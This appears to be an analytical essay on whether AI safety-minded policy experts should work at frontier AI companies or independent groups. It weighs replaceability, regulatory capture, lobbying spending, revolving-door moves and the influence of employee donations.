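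A new graduate is usually the easiest to replace. Suppose they would do 3 units of good in either job and the next candidate would do 2 in either. The graduate adds 1 unit in both cases, so the differences cancel out and the answer depends on K and D. The company would probably pay more and look better on a CV, but a think tank might give them publications and a reputation for independence, which also matter if they want to work in government.

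Many graduates won't have a think tank offer to weigh against a company job. *Survey results* (2025), by 80,000 Hours, draws on answers from 38 leaders of AI safety organisations, whose recommended ways to prepare for a job included BlueDot's courses and the Talos, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal fellowships. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, offers up to 45 places in its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, which requires no policy experience and pays ordinary fellows $18,000 for three months. A graduate choosing between a third temporary fellowship and a permanent company job could reasonably take the company job for a few years, provided the work isn't harmful. But when companies advertise policy jobs, they often ask for experience or contacts that a graduate doesn't have.

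The last premise is most plausible for a senior legislative expert, such as someone who has spent fifteen years drafting bills for a Senate committee. A frontier company can hire other former committee staff, and its executives will decide which bills to support, so Vc might be 8 and Rc 7. An advocacy group that can't match the salary may have to hire someone who has never drafted a bill, so Vi might be 8 and Ri 3. If K and D are zero, the company job would be 4 units worse than the independent one, even though the expert would do the same amount of good in both.

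That answer holds only if the advocacy group has no comparable candidate. The IAPS fellowship pays senior fellows more than ordinary ones and has attracted at least one very experienced official, a former principal deputy assistant secretary of the US Army. If fellowships like this produce enough senior candidates, Ri could rise to 7, and the expert would make the same difference in either job. The expert should also count their current Senate job as an alternative, since they may be even harder to replace in a legislator's office.

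A well-known independent researcher is hard to replace in either role, because few people could write a company's safety rules as well or criticise them with as much authority. If Vc is 10, Rc 4, Vi 9 and Ri 2, the company job comes out 1 unit worse. That difference is much too small to trust, since all four numbers are guesses and adding 2 to Vc would reverse the answer.

These numbers omit two things that count against joining. First, a company can often get some of the researcher's help without hiring them. In 2025 GovAI gave frontier companies feedback on their safety frameworks, and its researchers studied how outsiders could check whether companies were following those frameworks. The company would therefore still get some help if the researcher turned the job down, so taking it would add less than 6 units. Second, the researcher would give up some of their reputation for independence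 and might not fully recover it after leaving, which lowers K.

The case for joining a company is stronger if the researcher's independent work has stalled for lack of information that only a company has, such as how engineers apply a safety rule in the week before a launch. Their work outside may then be worth much less than their reputation suggests, and a year or two at a company could be the best way to make it useful again.

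## Effects on AI governance as a whole

If many safety-minded people get similar offers within a few years, AI governance can end up worse off even if each of them chooses sensibly.

Suppose ten experts outside the companies each have a 20% chance of noticing a serious flaw in a frontier company's safety report. The chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. If one expert takes a company job, the chance drops to 87%, so that person can reasonably think their departure hardly matters. If seven do, it drops to 49%.

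Suppose the good each expert would do inside the company is worth 5 percentage points on the same scale. While all ten are outside, each compares a gain of 5 points with a loss of less than 3, and accepts the job. But if seven experts move, the total gain is 35 points and the total loss is about 40. People can easily make this mistake, because someone weighing an offer rarely knows how many others have one.

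The experts who stay may also speak up less. Someone who finds a flaw might not mention it because a friend wrote the report, or because they hope to work at the company next year. If each expert who finds the flaw keeps quiet half the time, all ten together expose it about 65% of the time, roughly as often as five outspoken experts would.

The example uses made-up numbers and ignores newcomers. The non-technical AI safety workforce grew about fivefold between 2022 and 2025, which makes up for many departures. But a recent graduate may not be able to tell whether a test of a frontier model was any good, and nobody outside a company can check results it doesn't share. The departures that matter most are probably those of the few experienced people who know enough to question what a company publishes.

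### Concentration in one company

When Joe Carlsmith explained his move to Anthropic, he took seriously the objection that the company was already absorbing too much of the safety community's talent. Concentrating talent there could encourage groupthink, make people reluctant to criticise Anthropic, and leave the community very vulnerable if the company went wrong. He joined anyway because he thought Anthropic was a notably better place for his own work on Claude's character. He also saw some benefit in having many colleagues who shared his concerns about safety.

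When safety-minded policy staff mostly work at Anthropic, its competitors can have fewer internal critics. A safety-minded lobbyist may be more comfortable at Anthropic than at OpenAI, but OpenAI probably needs their dissent more.

Nobody has published a count of safety-minded policy staff at each company, so it is hard to say how far this has gone. Most of the former AI safety fellows in Clay's sample worked at nonprofits, so the companies don't seem to have taken most of the newer talent. But the sample is a poor guide to senior people, whose departure would do the most damage.

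### What 17 interviews found about industry influence

Wei and colleagues count a law as regulatory capture only if it is bad and companies influenced it, so a good law that companies lobbied for doesn't qualify.

Kevin Wei held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. He showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

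| Channel | How it works | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby, hold private meetings and host dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies influence researchers through funding, computing power and jobs | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold information or release only what helps them | 9 |
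| Status | Officials defer to people with technical or social prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence press coverage | 7 |

These counts don't measure how much each channel changed policy, and the list may have prompted some of the answers. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, although many worried about the industry's influence. The United States had hardly any such policy to capture in early 2024, so their view is a weak guide to the situation now. Most feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which is what many commentators on AI mean by capture.

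Safety-minded staff help set the agenda even if they never lobby anyone. One think tank executive worried that voluntary policies like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in effect set the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues don't think this is always harmful, and note that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

The interviewers contacted nobody who was then working at a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviews are good evidence of how informed outsiders saw the companies, but they can't show what the companies' policy staff were trying to achieve or had prevented.

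### Capture through status and friendship

The law professor James Kwak used the term "cultural capture" to explain how bank regulators came to share the industry's outlook before the 2008 financial crisis. Officials can come to favour an industry because they identify with its people, know them socially, or look up to them, even if they take no bribe and don't hope for a job.

Wei and colleagues heard no suggestion that officials identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak described in finance, but their interviewees did see influence through personal relationships and status. One said an executive's many friendships were a key reason the executive had such a voice in policy debates. Another said elected officials wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO".

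For safety-minded staff, friendship with officials probably matters more than glamour. Suppose an official and an Anthropic policy employee met on a fellowship and became friends. While drafting a reporting rule, the official messages the friend to ask whether 72 hours is a realistic deadline. The friend replies within minutes with a good, honest account of what the deadline would mean for Anthropic's engineers. Nobody has done anything improper, but the official has heard the company's difficulties first and in the most sympathetic form, and has no similar contact among the people a future accident would harm.

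Many interviewees thought targeted measures could do little about this. Ethics rules can't easily restrict friendships, and officials who avoided everyone at the companies would know much less about AI.

### Do respected employees win too much trust?

The misallocation argument's third premise is that company positions get undue trust because safety advocates respect the people who present them. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a similar case in the cryptocurrency industry. An exchange had hired former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime, and some of its people appeared at a congressional hearing. They mixed helpful information with points that suited the company, and their real expertise made those points harder to discount.

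The reaction to Anthropic's 2026 draft bill counts against a strong version of the premise. Safety advocates have a great deal of goodwill toward Anthropic, yet they criticized the draft in detail within days of Politico publishing it. But they could do so only because somebody leaked it. Congressional offices already had the text before then, and an aide who thought of Anthropic as the responsible company might have taken it for the safety community's view. There is no evidence that any aide did, but undue trust would do the most harm while a draft is still private.

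Trust also depends on the audience. Officials who dislike the safety community will trust a company less if it employs people from that community, as Anthropic found with the Trump administration. So the premise is most plausible when a sympathetic official privately receives a technical proposal they can't easily check, and much less plausible for published proposals.

Researchers could directly and fairly cheaply test whether legislative aides scrutinize a proposal less when it comes from a respected safety researcher. They could send aides a proposal with a loophole and randomly attribute it to a respected safety researcher at a frontier company, an ordinary company lobbyist, or an independent institute. If the researcher's reputation reduces scrutiny, fewer aides would find the loophole when the proposal is attributed to the researcher than when it is attributed to the lobbyist. Nobody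 seems to have run this test.

### What news reports can establish

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, are much more alarmed than Wei's interviewees, and want policymakers and the public to treat capture as an emergency. They compiled a list of 27 ways companies capture regulation, drawing on earlier research, news stories and more than ten months of weekly expert discussions. They then searched 100 news articles for these patterns and found 249 instances.

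Of the 100 articles, 25 were collected by experts because they concerned capture, and 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles and 3% of the Reuters ones. For the revolving door, the figures were 24% and 5%. The frequencies therefore depend heavily on who chose the articles and why.

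They also depend on judgement. Two researchers read each article separately, and they initially picked exactly the same patterns for only 21 of the 100. For 35 articles they had no pattern in common. They resolved differences by discussion and dropped examples they couldn't agree on. One pattern, "ethics washing", covers companies that pose as guardians of safety without taking meaningful action. Leicht and Hermle might well apply it to Anthropic's safety policy, while 80,000 Hours probably wouldn't.

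News articles can show that an official joined a company or that an executive made a particular argument. Birhane and colleagues found ten prominent revolving-door cases, six of them in the United States, and in four of the ten an official still owned part of a company while in office. News reports are a poor guide to how common quiet influence is, since a routine meeting between a lobbyist and an aide isn't news. They also rarely show whether that influence changed a law. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* includes a similar warning about drawing causal conclusions.

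### Lobbyists and spending

Federal disclosures give a better picture of routine lobbying. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, found that 3,570 people lobbied on AI issues in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. The count includes anyone who reported lobbying on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles at least once, and many of them work mostly on other subjects.

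Many lobbyists have several clients, and Tanglis and O'Grady counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client separately, for a total of 6,110 for the year. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the pairings, and unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients accounted for the other 18%.

The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the top 31 clients. If every safety-minded lobbyist left those two companies, Congress would still hear mostly from business. But a lobbyist who moved from a company to an advocacy group would join a much smaller side, where one more person makes a bigger difference.

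Frontier companies also spend less on federal lobbying than the largest technology firms. According to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), Meta spent nearly $6 million in the second quarter of 2026 and Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $5.3 million. Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. Together with Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, these four companies paid 324 lobbyists, about one for every 1.5 members of Congress.

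But the frontier companies' spending is growing quickly. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). By POGO's count, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta remained the biggest spender among the large technology firms, at $5.9 million (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

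Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* put payments to Washington lobbyists for AI-related work, across all industries, at almost $130 million in 2025. Election spending is larger. Major AI players were putting almost $200 million into super PACs by April 2026, according to an expert quoted by Fortune (2026).

Such totals can hide disagreements between the companies. Fortune also reported that OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would free frontier developers from liability for some disasters, including ones that kill or seriously injure 100 people. Anthropic backed a competing bill that would impose new safety duties on developers.

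The disclosures also leave out influence that doesn't legally count as lobbying. Tanglis and O'Grady give the example of Rich Glick, a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. His consulting firm represents a data centre trade group in talks over the rules of a power market that covers all or part of 13 states. The group's members include OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Moves between companies, government and nonprofits

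Public records and news reports document moves in every direction.

| Person | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | US AI Safety Institute | Anthropic |
| Cédric O | French government | Mistral |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | UK AI Security Institute |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center | US AI Safety Institute |
| Allan Dafoe | GovAI | Google DeepMind |
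| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Carnegie Endowment | Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI | AVERI |
| Tom Cunningham | OpenAI | METR |

Some people have worked in all three sectors. Leung helped found GovAI before she joined OpenAI, and Christiano worked at OpenAI before he founded the Alignment Research Center. The UK institute got two people who already knew how a frontier company works, something that would have taken a career civil servant years to learn.

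Kelly's move is harder to judge. She was the first director of the US institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, when it agreed in 2024 to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. She joined Anthropic the next year to lead work on socially beneficial uses of AI. That isn't a lobbying job, and there is no evidence that she favoured the company while in government. But her move shows her successors that a company they test might later hire them.

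Cédric O, France's former digital minister, is a clearer example of what critics fear. Two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mentioned him independently. He was known as a critic of the technology industry, but after becoming involved with the French AI company Mistral, he lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from parts of the EU's AI Act.

Other interviewees didn't think the revolving door was a major problem yet. One expected it to grow once agencies had rules to enforce, perhaps to the scale seen in the defence industry, because an agency's reading of a single line in a rule could decide whether a company survived. The people who wrote the first AI rules would then be especially valuable to the companies.

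The table can't show which direction is most common, because it lists well-known people whose moves made news. News outlets rarely report on a junior analyst who leaves a think tank for a company.

### Regulators who may later join the industry

Studies of other regulators show that the prospect of an industry job can make officials either more lenient or stricter. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. These examiners were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, which suggests that they were trying to improve their job prospects. The extra patents tended to be of lower quality, as measured by how often later patents cited them.

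Ed deHaan and colleagues found nearly the opposite in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). They followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, who worked on 284 civil cases over misleading company accounts. Overall, lawyers who later joined private law firms had got tougher results, probably because law firms want to hire people who have shown they can win difficult cases. Some of the tests showed signs of leniency, particularly among lawyers in Washington.

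The difference probably has something to do with how visible the work is and who might later hire the person doing it. An SEC lawyer argues in public against skilled opponents, and many law firms can see the result. A patent examiner makes many obscure decisions, some of them about a firm that might later hire the examiner.

Work at an AI testing institute looks more like patent examination in both respects. Staff may test models in private, and only a handful of companies build models like the ones they test. An official who wants to be stricter than a company would like could still build a reputation that other employers value, but there need to be other employers to move to. Plenty of good jobs at universities, independent auditors and insurers would therefore make AI regulators less dependent on the companies. Publishing test results would help too, because staff could then become known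 for finding problems.

Temporary bans on joining regulated companies would reduce the temptation to be lenient, but they might also discourage technical experts from entering government. Wei and colleagues accept this trade-off, and also point to better ethics reviews and to better salaries and working conditions for regulators.

### Suspicion of independent groups

Independent groups can lose credibility because of their ties to AI companies, even if they take no instructions from those companies. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding Horizon fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies, and that it had links to OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president. These links didn't show that any fellow had acted on a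 company's behalf, but a senator's office that hosted a fellow now had to explain the connection.

The most prominent accusation came two years later from David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI. Replying to an essay by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, he accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held it mainly responsible for the surge of state AI regulation, which he said was hurting start-ups.

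Dario Amodei answered with a blog post that emphasised Anthropic's cooperation with the administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. He also argued that Anthropic had no reason to hurt start-ups, since many were its customers, and that California's SB 53 exempted smaller companies from its main requirements.

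The history of SB 53 doesn't support Sacks's account, since Anthropic endorsed the bill only days before it passed. But if people believe him, the work of the advocacy groups that sponsored the bill looks like part of an Anthropic campaign. OpenAI also suspected that Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, was behind one of those groups, Encode.

The ties behind such suspicions are partly real. Safety advocates and Anthropic staff often share friends and funders, and people regularly move between the two groups. Anthropic made the problem worse by donating to Public First Action, which Brad Carson had co-founded while he was president of ARI. ARI has since asked Congress for stronger rules than Anthropic's draft contained, which is better evidence of its independence than a denial would be.

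Each new hire from an advocacy group adds a little to the impression that the group and the company are on the same side. That impression mostly harms the new hire's former colleagues, usually the next time they testify, and does very little harm to the person who moved.

### Staying friendly with the companies

The blogger Scott Alexander asked in 2022 why people who thought AI might kill everyone were on such good terms with the companies building it. He said AI safety worked like an imagined "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace went to the same parties, and an activist might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron.

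He still thought the argument for turning against the companies was weak. The companies' safety teams did good work, and the companies gave those teams money and access to the newest models. Attacking AI companies could also alienate the wider community of AI researchers, whom the safety field needed to recruit. Public shaming would mostly hurt DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, because they were the most likely to feel ashamed. If they slowed down, less careful competitors could overtake them.

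Alexander considered working with the companies on rules so burdensome that only the three leading ones could keep doing AI research, and only slowly. He disliked this as a "sort-of-libertarian" but would have accepted it if nothing else worked. He didn't propose it on behalf of any company, but passages like this make accusations such as Sacks's easier to believe.

Later events have weakened parts of the argument. OpenAI has subpoenaed its critics, and its president has funded a campaign against a safety bill's sponsor. Alexander was also writing about relations with the companies in general, and most of his examples concerned technical work. An advocate can stay on good terms with Anthropic's researchers, read their papers and go to their parties without joining the company's lobbying team.

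His point about access is still good. Wei's interviewees described officials who knew little about advanced AI and companies that decided what to tell them. Someone has to bring that knowledge out, and former employees are well placed to do it. Brundage now uses what he learned at OpenAI to argue for outside audits. The field gains most from company jobs when people leave after a few years, with permission to talk and no shares in the company. If most people stay, or leave to lobby for another company, the knowledge mostly stays in the industry.

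Donations from employees could be an even larger gain. TechCrunch estimates that Anthropic staff pledges and matching contributions total about $76 billion. About 500 people work on non-technical AI safety. If each costs $300,000 a year, which is a generous guess, the entire field costs $150 million a year, and 1% of the $76 billion would fund it for five years. Most of the money will presumably go to other causes, and donations can't quickly increase the number of people with fifteen years' experience of drafting bills, but institutes could use them to offer such people secure jobs and much better salaries.

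The money would also tie those institutes to Anthropic. Until donors sell their shares, a report that hurts Anthropic's share price also shrinks the next grant. Staff might soften their criticism without being asked, and opponents would bring up the funding. AVERI's policy of having no majority donor is a sensible start. An institute could also limit how much of its budget comes from employees of any one AI company. It could ask donors to sell their shares and pay several years' support in advance, so that it could publish criticism without putting the next year's salaries at risk.
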